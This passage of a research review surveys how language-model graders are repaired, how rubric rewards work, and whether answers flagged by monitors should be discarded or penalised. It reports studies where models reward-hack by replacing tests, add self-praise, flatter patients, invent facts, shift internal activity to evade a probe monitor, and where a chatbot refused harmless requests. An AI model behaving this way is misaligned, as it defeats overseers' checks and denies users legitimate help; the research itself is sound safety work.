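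The best results came from training each new grader on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the language model from its original weights. When the researchers continued from an over-optimised model instead, it often failed to recover, even with a better grader. A developer who wants to keep training the same model therefore has to stop each round before the model is severely over-optimised.

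A developer may be able to get some of the benefit without new labels. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, searched an old collection for comparisons that resembled what the model was currently writing. In their small study, retraining the grader on 2,000 of these comparisons each round worked better than training it once on 2,000 random ones. Against training on 75,000 random comparisons, the results after two rounds were mixed, with two versions of the method winning 55% of match-ups and two winning 41%.

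The amount of feedback also limits the possible gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that grows roughly as

> √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. It follows that a developer should let the divergence grow only about as fast as log M. Optimising less than this wastes feedback, and optimising more risks exploiting the grader's errors. The researchers checked the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although for the smallest grader they could not distinguish √log M from log M.

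Taken literally, the formula means that 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 40%, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a reward with more labels. But the proof assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing anything about the quality of the answers. A developer repairing a grader chooses them after seeing what the model has learned to write, and Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also tested the graders only with best-of-n and a reweighting of existing answers, not by training a model against them.

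### Ye and Benton's experiments

The best evidence on repairing a grader for writing tasks comes from Ye and Benton's May 2026 work, which used two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words on suggested topics. In the second, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and was asked to plan the best first experiment that would take one researcher about a week.

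Claude Opus 4.1 judged stories in place of the human expert, and Claude Opus 4.5 did the same for research plans. Each gave a written critique and a score out of 100. The story judge's instructions required logical coherence and sound technique, and discouraged clichés and explicit philosophical musings. For research plans, a score of 50 meant the work was at the level of a median alignment researcher.

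The expert was too expensive to score every draft, so a weaker model served as the everyday grader. Training then went round a loop:

1. The generator trains against the weaker grader's scores.
2. Training stops when over-optimisation sets in.
3. The expert critiques a sample of the generator's latest work.
4. The grader learns from these critiques, and training resumes.

The experiments that fine-tuned the grader updated it at intervals fixed in advance, ranging from 250 to 800 training steps. The story experiment used no KL penalty, so only stopping training and updating the grader kept the generator from exploiting it.

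The table shows how much the generator improved with each kind of grader, where 100% is the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. It also shows how many times fewer expert judgements each method needed than direct training.

| Grader | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8% | 39% |
| New rubrics or examples in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
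| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The simplest repair changed only the grader's prompt and left its weights alone. A language model read a set of stories, along with the weak grader's and the expert's reasoning and scores, and wrote a new rubric. It was told to find systematic gaps in the weak grader's judgement, work out how heavily the expert weighed each quality, and turn the results into a complete grading prompt. It was also told to concentrate on why one story deserved a higher score than another, because reinforcement learning depends on the differences between scores, not their overall level. In another version, the grader's prompt contained examples of the expert's grading.

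These changes helped with stories but not with research plans, where the uncorrected grader had already reached 39%. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit scoring guidance.

Fine-tuning on the expert's full written judgements worked much better. For stories, the largest version began with 20,000 judgements and added 10,000 at each update. The smallest began with 3,000 and added 1,500, and its training became unstable in later rounds. Research plans needed fewer judgements, and even starting with 3,000 recovered the whole gap.

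A small amount of fine-tuning can make a grader worse. In the story experiment, the grader's agreement with the expert at first fell below its starting level, and the team needed somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 judgements to get past this stage.

Ye and Benton also trained new generators from scratch with graders saved from different rounds. Generators trained with the second- or third-round grader recovered the whole gap, but those trained with the first-round grader did not. The first-round grader had learned only from the untrained generator's stories, so a grader seems to need examples of what a trained generator writes. This supports the case for fresh feedback and agrees with Wolf and colleagues' findings.

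### Written comments and bare scores

One of Ye and Benton's graders was trained only to predict the expert's score, without the critiques. Although it had as many judgements as the largest story experiment, over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought the grader back into close agreement with the expert on the generator's current stories, but the agreement collapsed again within a few hundred steps.

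A grader can learn more from a critique than from a score alone. If the expert gives a story 45 because the ending contradicts the opening, a grader trained on the critique learns to detect contradictions. A grader trained only on the score can predict it from anything that happens to be common in weak stories, such as an unusual length or too many adjectives. The generator can then raise its score by changing the length or the adjectives without fixing the ending.

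However, the grader trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before scoring each new story, while the other gave a number immediately. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the richer feedback from the effect of reasoning about each story.

In another variation, the grader learned from the expert's comments without the scores. It read the comments on a story, then wrote its own assessment. The researchers discarded assessments in which the grader mentioned having seen the comments and fine-tuned it on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as full judgements did with the same amount of data.

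That result is useful because people are better at explaining problems than at giving consistent numbers. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10 and found that the scores drifted as the labellers got used to the model's changing output. They proposed asking labellers to describe what was wrong instead, since two people may disagree about which problem in a summary is worst but still accept that both problems are real.

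### Predicting whether a grader will help

A full training run is an expensive way to find out whether a grader is any good. Ye and Benton derive a cheaper test. For a prompt x, let R(x,y) be the expert's score for a story y, and let π(y|x) be the probability that the generator writes it. If a training step changes that probability by Δπ(y|x), the expert's average score changes by

> the sum of Δπ(y|x) R(x,y) over all y

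The grader's advantage, A(x,y), is the amount by which its score for a story exceeds its average score for that prompt. Suppose training raises or lowers each story's probability in proportion to this advantage, so that Δπ = ηπA, where η is the size of the step. The change in the expert's score is then

> η × the average of R(x,y) A(x,y) over the generator's stories

A averages zero for each prompt, so we can subtract the expert's average from R without changing the result, which is η times the average product of the two advantages. Dividing this average by the standard deviations of both graders' scores gives their correlation on that prompt. Averaging these correlations over prompts gives the advantage correlation.

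For example, suppose the expert gives four stories on one topic 70, 60, 50 and 40, and the grader gives them 80, 60, 70 and 50. The expert's advantages are 15, 5, −5 and −15, and the grader's are 15, −5, 5 and −15. The paired advantages have an average product of 100, and both sets of scores have a variance of 125, so the correlation is 0.8. By this estimate, training on the grader's scores should also raise the expert's scores.

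A comparison of two graders has to use responses to the same prompt. If both graders score ghost stories higher than stories about tax returns, their scores will correlate across a mixed collection even if they rank the ghost stories differently. The generator can't change the topic it is given, so agreement about topics doesn't help it learn.

Graders with a higher advantage correlation were generally better to train against, but in some later rounds the expert's scores fell even though the correlation was positive. Ye and Benton also made a more direct estimate from the gradients during training, but it too predicted improvement at many points where the expert's scores were falling.

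One problem is that the calculation applies to one small step from the generator's current output. Suppose one story in a thousand contains a trick that earns 100 from the grader and 0 from the expert, and the rest are scored like the four stories above. The trick lowers the correlation only from 0.80 to about 0.77. But training favours the trick more strongly than any story without it, and after enough steps most of the generator's stories may contain it.

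The derivation also assumes that each story's probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a real network. Ye and Benton suggest, as a further reason, that quality is easier to lose than to gain. Incoherence, invented facts or excessive length can suddenly ruin the scores. They needed on the order of 1,000 scored samples to measure the correlation clearly, so repeating the test throughout training would use up much of the expert feedback the method is meant to save.

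### How far the evidence reaches

Ye and Benton tried only two tasks, with one or two training runs for each method. Results differed more between methods than between runs, but runs with identical data still varied noticeably. With Haiku 4.5, over-optimisation was more sudden, and further updates often did little to improve the grader's agreement with the expert.

The expert was also a language model, so it didn't tire or change its standards over thousands of similar stories, as human experts might. Human experts would also disagree with one another. In the research experiment, the expert and the generator came from the same company, so they may have been more alike than a human researcher and a model would be. Because the same expert supplied the feedback and measured the results, recovering 100% of the gap means meeting that expert's standards. The experiments don't show whether human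 readers would prefer the stories.

Even the smallest story experiment started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at the first update. If a person takes ten minutes to critique a 1,000-word story, those 4,500 critiques would take 750 hours of human work.

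## The case for writing the standard down as a rubric

Much of that work would be unnecessary if the expert could write down what makes a story good. People who favour rubrics want developers to write down as much of the standard as they can. A classifier's standard exists only as millions of numerical weights that nobody can read, whereas with a written list, anyone can object to a criterion and propose a different wording. The developer can then change the grader's instructions the same day, without collecting new labels.

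Labels also contain a standard, but developers may not discover what it is until a model has learned it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases at OpenAI. When annotators ranked answers to people who had mentioned self-harm, some preferred those that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not help anyone elsewhere. In the other case, a chatbot trained with human safety labels refused every harmless request in the test set, which no annotator had asked for. Only a third of the labelled harmless requests had included a refusal as a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team had to add refusals to the data by hand and retrain.

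Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Constitutional AI* that developers always choose some set of principles for a model, even if they don't state them.

### From written principles to a reward

In Anthropic's method, the grader reads a conversation, two possible answers and one of 16 principles, picked at random. One principle is to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the grader gives the two answers become a training label. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a reward model on both.

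Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the people who produced the older labels had favoured evasion. The principles also influenced the chatbot only through a reward model, whose weights are as unreadable as any classifier's. After too much training, the chatbot began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers did not measure by how much.

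Mu and colleagues applied the written rules directly during reinforcement learning. They split OpenAI's policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology" or a statement that the answer criticises the user. A language model reads the request and the answer and estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. The total reward is

> R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

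where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness. To set the weights w, the team generated answers whose correct ranking followed from the rules and chose weights that reproduced this ranking, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. They needed human labels for only 518 answers, which they used to tune the grader's prompts. The table shows how people then rated three versions of the chatbot.

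| Training data or reward | Avoided unsafe content | Answered harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, although the version trained on human labels was safer. The rules made a larger difference on 790 unsafe requests from real users, raising the share of safe answers from 69% to 96% according to an automatic check. But the method needs a capable grader. The largest one judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 44%. Mu and colleagues also concede that it is harder to write rules for what makes a good essay, for example. They suggest using rules for faults that are easy to name, such as slang, and human preferences for qualities such as coherence.

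OpenAI's rules covered a few broad kinds of request. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote a separate rubric for each prompt. A strong language model read a good reference answer and turned it into 7 to 20 criteria. The grader saw the prompt, the new answer and the criteria, and marked each criterion as met (c = 1) or not (c = 0). The reward was the weighted share that the answer met:

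> r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

In another version, which did slightly better, the grader read the same criteria and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 35.9% after training with rubrics and 23.9% after training with a grader that had no rubric. It scored 31.7% when the grader was given a reference answer but no rubric, and 32.0% when the rubrics were written without a reference answer. Much of the benefit seems to depend on having a good reference answer. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

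OpenAI used written policies again in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two graders that see the user's request and the model's final answer. One scores how well the answer complies with the safety policy (s), and the other scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

> r = h × s

A clearly unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a good score by offering safe alternatives.

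The company also rewrote the policy. The old version required the model to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing. The new test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so the model may now describe car thieves' methods in broad terms.

In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for a model trained with refusal training. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy, so these results are some evidence that the written standard matches what other people want.

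### Scoring three stories

Suppose a user asks for a short adventure story in which nobody gets hurt. The model writes three drafts, all invented here.

> The wind blew the ladder down while Mara's brother was on the roof. Mara dragged it upright and held it while he climbed down. Remember, children: always ask a grown-up to hold the ladder.

> The cave smelled of salt, and the tide was coming in fast. Mara climbed the only rope to the clifftop and pulled it up behind her. She was halfway home before she remembered her brother.

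> Mara came to a dangerous river that smelled of mud. She swam across it. Then she came to another dangerous river that smelled of mud. She swam across it.

The river story goes on like this for forty rivers. The rubric below has five criteria and uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

| Criterion | Weight | Ladder | Cave | Rivers |
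|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets hurt | 1.0 | yes | no | yes |
| Somebody is in danger | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Mara's own actions end the danger she faces or sees | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| The story does not lecture | 0.9 | no | yes | yes |
| The place has a smell | 0.3 | no | yes | yes |
| Score | | 0.69 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The cave story scores higher than the ladder story, even though the brother in the cave has presumably drowned. This happens because the formula adds the criteria together, so a lecture and a missing smell lower the score more than a death does. Multiplying, as OpenAI did, solves this. If s is the score on the injury criterion and h is the combined score on the other four, multiplying them gives the cave story 0 and the ladder story 0.59.

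The river story gets full marks either way. Nobody would want to read it, but reinforcement learning would make the model more likely to write it. The developer could add a criterion against repetition, but would then have to check what kind of bad story meets all six criteria.

These scores also assume that the grader works out what happened to the brother. If it doesn't, the cave story gets 1.00 too.

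### Grader errors and missing criteria

A grader that overlooks the brother misapplies the rubric, but a grader can give the river story full marks while applying it correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. For evaluation they used a panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

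Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, the share rose over the course of training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker grader in much the same way.

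The researchers sorted 53,447 of these mistaken credits and found three common kinds, each making up roughly a third:

- The criterion asks for several things and the answer provides only some of them.
- The answer never states what the criterion requires, and the grader fills it in.
- The answer mentions the right topic but makes a different point.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A better grader therefore seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

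To look for missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three judges compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

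A stronger grader reduced the loss in overall quality here too, but did not eliminate it. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one, and even with the strong grader, the judges preferred the original model more often than the trained one.

A likely reason is that rubrics mostly list things to include. In 500 rubrics that the researchers examined, such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. This is only a correlation, but it could arise because a doctor can list the facts that an answer needs more completely than the ways it might ramble or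 mislead.

HealthBench has a milder version of the same imbalance, with 76% of the weight on things to include. A model can therefore raise its score partly by saying more, which makes Gunjal and colleagues' medical results weaker evidence. But their rubric-trained models also did up to 7% better, in relative terms, on multiple-choice science questions, where saying more would not help.

For the injury problem the imbalance is especially awkward, because "nobody gets hurt" is a criterion about leaving something out.

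### Planting a bias in the grader

Ordinary graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed in which they introduced one bias at a time. One grader scored answers against the rubric. Another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a chosen feature, which could be particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the total and also tracked the score without the bonus.

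The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, at very different times. On HealthBench, it began adding blessings at about step 68, the favoured words at step 91 and self-praise at step 460. It generally exploited a bias sooner if the favoured feature was already more common in good answers. On an instruction-following task, for example, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the model took 478 steps to exploit that bias. A biased grader can therefore look sound for hundreds of steps before the model starts to exploit it.

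Training with the grader that rewarded self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with the unbiased grader raised it to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could use the training logs to find the step at which the model began exploiting a bias. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the model was exploiting, then searched for the starting step. It detected the problem in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step in isolation, each missed the problem in three of the six runs. All six runs contained an exploited bias, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

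Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't need another grader. They put the rubric in the model's own prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. With the weak grader, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the grader's own score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training. It would not reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because it compares the model only with the rubric as written.

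### Three repairs

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step. It scores all drafts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only when that criterion is kept.

Suppose a draft's lead over the average draft is the sum of contributions a₁, a₂ and so on from the different criteria, and training drops each criterion with probability f. Before any rescaling, the lead has

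> mean (1 − f) × (a₁ + a₂ + …)

> variance f(1 − f) × (a₁² + a₂² + …)

The mean shrinks by the same factor for every draft, so on average dropout does not change which drafts score highest. The variance of a draft's lead depends on how many criteria contribute to it. With f = 0.5, a lead of one point from a single criterion has a variance of 0.25, while the same lead spread evenly over four criteria has a variance of 0.0625. The model should therefore learn one-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

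The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. Late in training, dropping about half the criteria gave a score from the stronger judge of 30.1% on a hard part of HealthBench, compared with 28.2% when none were dropped. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the scores were 57.4% and 50.4%. The ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. On the HealthBench questions, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. A rival method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the drafts was also worse than dropping none.

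Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria as a group improved the results further.

Dropout mainly helps with the grader's mistakes. The river story meets all five criteria, so dropping some of them can't lower its score.

Another fix is to have a program check whatever it can. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images, such as charts. A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. A language model judges the remaining criteria without the image, so it can't work out the answer itself and credit the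 response for it.

This system averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for training only on checkable final answers. Those gains come from the whole system. In a separate test using answers designed to fool the grader, the program checks cut the rate of undeserved credit from 21.2% to 18.0%. For answers that never reached a conclusion, the rate fell from 15.1% to 11.5%. These improvements are modest, but a model in training can exploit the same grading mistake thousands of times. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also reports a study in which combining program-checked rewards with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

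Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion, so the cave story would earn nothing as long as the grader noticed the brother. A program can't help the grader notice him. The system does not let a language model answer "true" to a complicated question and then have a program check for that word, because the language model would still be making the judgement.

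Of these repairs, only revising the rubric during training can add a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues propose it as a next step, and Wang and colleagues list it as a possible remedy, but neither group tested it. The existing evidence is limited. Bai and colleagues' rewritten principles seemed to help. Rajendhran and colleagues' deduction for purple prose did not fully eliminate it, and Ye and Benton's rewritten grading prompts helped much less than fine-tuning the grader did.

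A rubric makes the standard visible, so people who disagree about whether a lecture is worse than a missing smell can see the weights and change them. But a grader applying "nobody gets hurt" still has to work out what happened in the cave, just as Redwood's labellers had to interpret their written definition. Better graders can reduce mistakes of this kind. The remaining difficulty falls to the rubric's writer, who must anticipate problems like the forty rivers or read enough of the model's stories to find them.

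## Whether flagged answers should be discarded or penalised

During reinforcement learning, a model will keep writing some answers that fail the developer's standard, however that standard is expressed. The developer has to choose between screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the update, and a penalty, which lowers their reward.

People who prefer discarding flagged answers worry that a penalty teaches the model to describe injuries in ways the classifier misses. Those who prefer a penalty object that discarding an answer doesn't make the model less likely to produce it. Bad behaviour also comes with habits the classifier doesn't flag, and a penalty discourages those too.

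The most direct evidence comes from coding tasks with a deliberate loophole. A program can identify exactly which answers exploit it, so researchers can compare a perfect monitor with flawed ones. A monitor here is anything that flags answers, such as a program, a classifier or a grader.

### Four answers to one problem

Most of these experiments use GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.

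Suppose a model tries a programming problem four times. It solves the problem once, cheats once by replacing the tests, and fails twice. The honest solution and the hack each score 1, and the failures score 0. The table shows the update each answer receives if the developer does nothing, leaves the hack out, or lowers its score to 0 or −1. Leaving the hack out also removes its score from the average and the standard deviation.

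| Answer | Untreated | Hack left out | Hack scored 0 | Hack scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Hack | +1.00 | none | −0.58 | −1.41 |
| Failure | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Failure | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.58 | 0 |

If flagged answers are neither discarded nor penalised, training reinforces hacks as strongly as honest solutions. Replacing the tests is much easier than solving a hard problem, so hacks soon outnumber honest solutions.

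The honest solution gets the same update whether the developer leaves the hack out or scores it −1. Leaving it out puts all the negative weight on the two honest failures, so the model learns to avoid those, whereas a score of −1 puts all of it on the hack. If the developer scores the hack 0, it counts as one more wrong answer.

The choice matters more when a problem is too hard for the model. If it hacks once and fails three times, discarding the hack leaves three equal scores, so the model learns nothing from the group. Scoring the hack 0 has the same result. Scoring it −1 discourages the hack, but it also lowers the group's average, so the three failures each get an update of +0.58. This correctly teaches the model to prefer failing to cheating, but it also reinforces the failed answers.

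### The benchmark of December 2025

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but not that the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Before training, the model exploited this loophole, or tried to, in only 0.09% of answers.

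In every untreated run, the model found the loophole within about 100 training steps. After 200 steps, the models hacked about 79% of the test problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

The penalty in this benchmark equalled the reward for a correct solution, so a flagged hack scored the same as a wrong answer, as in the "scored 0" column above. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, and the researchers could not explain why.

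They had expected perfect screening to remove hacking entirely. The monitor flagged an answer only if it failed the real tests and passed its own, so a correct solution that also replaced the tests still earned the full reward. During the screening runs, the habit of replacing the tests grew, and a few real hacks appeared alongside it. The penalty runs showed little or no such growth. This is the best direct evidence that a penalty also works against habits the monitor doesn't flag, although the difference was only 0.9 percentage points.

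The gap was wider with less accurate monitors. The researchers made some of these by flipping a random 10% or 30% of the perfect monitor's verdicts. They also trained a probe on the model's internal activity and used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a grader. They ran each combination of monitor and method three times.

With the probe, none of the penalty runs ended in hacking, but one of the screening runs did. With the grader, two of the three screening runs ended in hacking, while the penalty still gave some protection against it. The grader classified only half of the answers correctly during training. It detected roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, so most of its mistakes must have been false alarms.

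Some of the failed runs showed signs that the model was adapting to the monitor.

After adjusting for the monitor's accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with the penalty (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the monitor wrongly flags a good answer, screening only discards it, but a penalty trains the model against everything in it, because GRPO gives the whole answer a single score instead of scoring each line of code.

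Three runs per setting are too few to show whether screening or the penalty works better. Most runs ended either with no hacking or with hacking in 40% to 60% of answers, so an average over three runs mainly reflects how many of them ended with hacking. For example, the penalty with a 90% accurate monitor averaged 15% hacking because of one bad run. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run, a difference that could easily be chance.

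### How large a penalty has to be

In the failed penalty run, the benchmark gave 0.5 for properly formatted code and another 3 for passing the tests. The penalty for a flagged hack was 3, so a hack that the monitor caught kept 0.5 and one that it missed earned 3.5. With nine in ten caught, the average hack earned 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer, so training favoured hacking over failing. The researchers calculated that raising the penalty to 4 would have reduced the average to −0.1, though honest answers flagged by mistake would also have lost more.

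The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let c be the reward for passing the tests, p the penalty, and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. As before, f is the monitor's false negative rate and g its false positive rate. Leaving out the format reward, which both kinds of answer receive, a hack earns c − (1 − f)p on average and an honest attempt earns sc − gp. Honest attempts pay better if

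> p(1 − f − g) > c(1 − s)

When the penalty equals the reward, as in the benchmark, this becomes

> s > f + g

If a monitor is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, honest answers get a higher average reward than hacking only on problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time. Qwen3-4B's solve rate on the training problems started at about 20%, so hacking was still better rewarded on many of them.

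A larger penalty or a better monitor makes the condition easier to meet. Easier problems do too, because they raise s. In later work by the same researchers, all untreated runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set.

Screening fails differently, because when the monitor flags most of a group, the update depends on the few answers that remain. Suppose a group of 16 contains eight wrong answers and eight hacks, and the monitor catches seven of the hacks. Without screening or a penalty, each hack would get an update of +1. With screening, the hack it missed gets +2.83, and the other seven are discarded, so no update discourages them. In one failed run, the monitor was flagging over half of all answers when hacking rose sharply.

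If the developer instead scores the seven caught hacks −1, the missed one still gets +2.29, but each caught one gets −1.04. If all eight use the same trick, these values sum to about −5, so training discourages the trick overall. If the missed hack differs from the rest, for instance because it includes a reassuring comment, training favours that difference. The eight wrong answers also get +0.63 each.

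### Ten runs instead of three

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) is a larger study by the same researchers. They gave each setting ten runs, doubled the length of training on the coding task and added two other tasks. They also used more realistic monitors. The main probe was trained on general examples of deception, and the grader, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, had instructions that didn't mention the loophole.

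Penalties did much worse under these conditions. With either monitor, most coding runs still ended in hacking when the penalty equalled the reward. The formula above partly explains this. In tests on the coding task, the probe missed 49% of hacks and flagged about 10% of other answers, so honest answers would get more reward than hacks on average only on problems the model solved more than 59% of the time. With the grader, that threshold was about 36%.

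But the formula can't be the whole explanation. A monitor with random errors in 30% of cases did at least as well as both the probe and the grader, although its f + g of 60% means it should have done no better than the probe and worse than the grader. Wong and colleagues point out that a real monitor's errors have a pattern that a model can learn, while random errors don't.

This also helps to reconcile the two studies. In the December study, the probe did better than a more accurate monitor with random errors, but it had learned from hacks in which trained models used this kind of loophole. In the November study, probes trained on examples from the coding task again suppressed hacking.

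The researchers now recommend screening out flagged answers when the monitor is a probe. Penalising those answers taught the model to shift its internal activity so that the probe's score fell even when the text stayed the same, which screening did not do. Screening didn't stop all the hacking, because the model could still write hacks that the probe had never been able to recognise. Screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a grader.

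Evidence for this advice from the other two tasks is mixed. In one, the model answered patients' questions and could earn half the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. A combination of screening, a more sensitive probe and easier questions cut this flattery by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and each change contributed. In the other, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by adding invented facts. The same combination cut this fabrication by only 9 points, and screening made the result slightly worse. A penalty from a stronger, more sensitive grader cut it by 86.2 points.

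The size of the penalty also mattered. A penalty of half the reward for a correct solution did nothing to stop hacking, which is expected because a hack that the monitor caught still earned 2 points, compared with 0.5 for a wrong answer. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but when the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that returned only wrong answers.

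These results all come from a single small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers. No method in the study stopped hacking completely without reducing performance.

### Clean answers that taught a model to cheat

Screening relies on the assumption that an answer with a good result is safe to learn from. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and colleagues tested this in 2025 with coding problems that each included a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A model could pass every test only by adding a special case for the wrong one.

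The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to add special cases, and it did so in 28% of its answers. They drew ten answers per problem, chose ones that solved the problem honestly and removed any remaining hacks, checking many examples by hand. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning followed by its code. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction that encouraged hacking.

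On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks. That comparison is uneven, though, because the training on hacks kept the instruction that encouraged hacking, and a model trained that way may learn to hack mainly when asked. When the team kept the instruction and trained on the clean examples, hacking fell.

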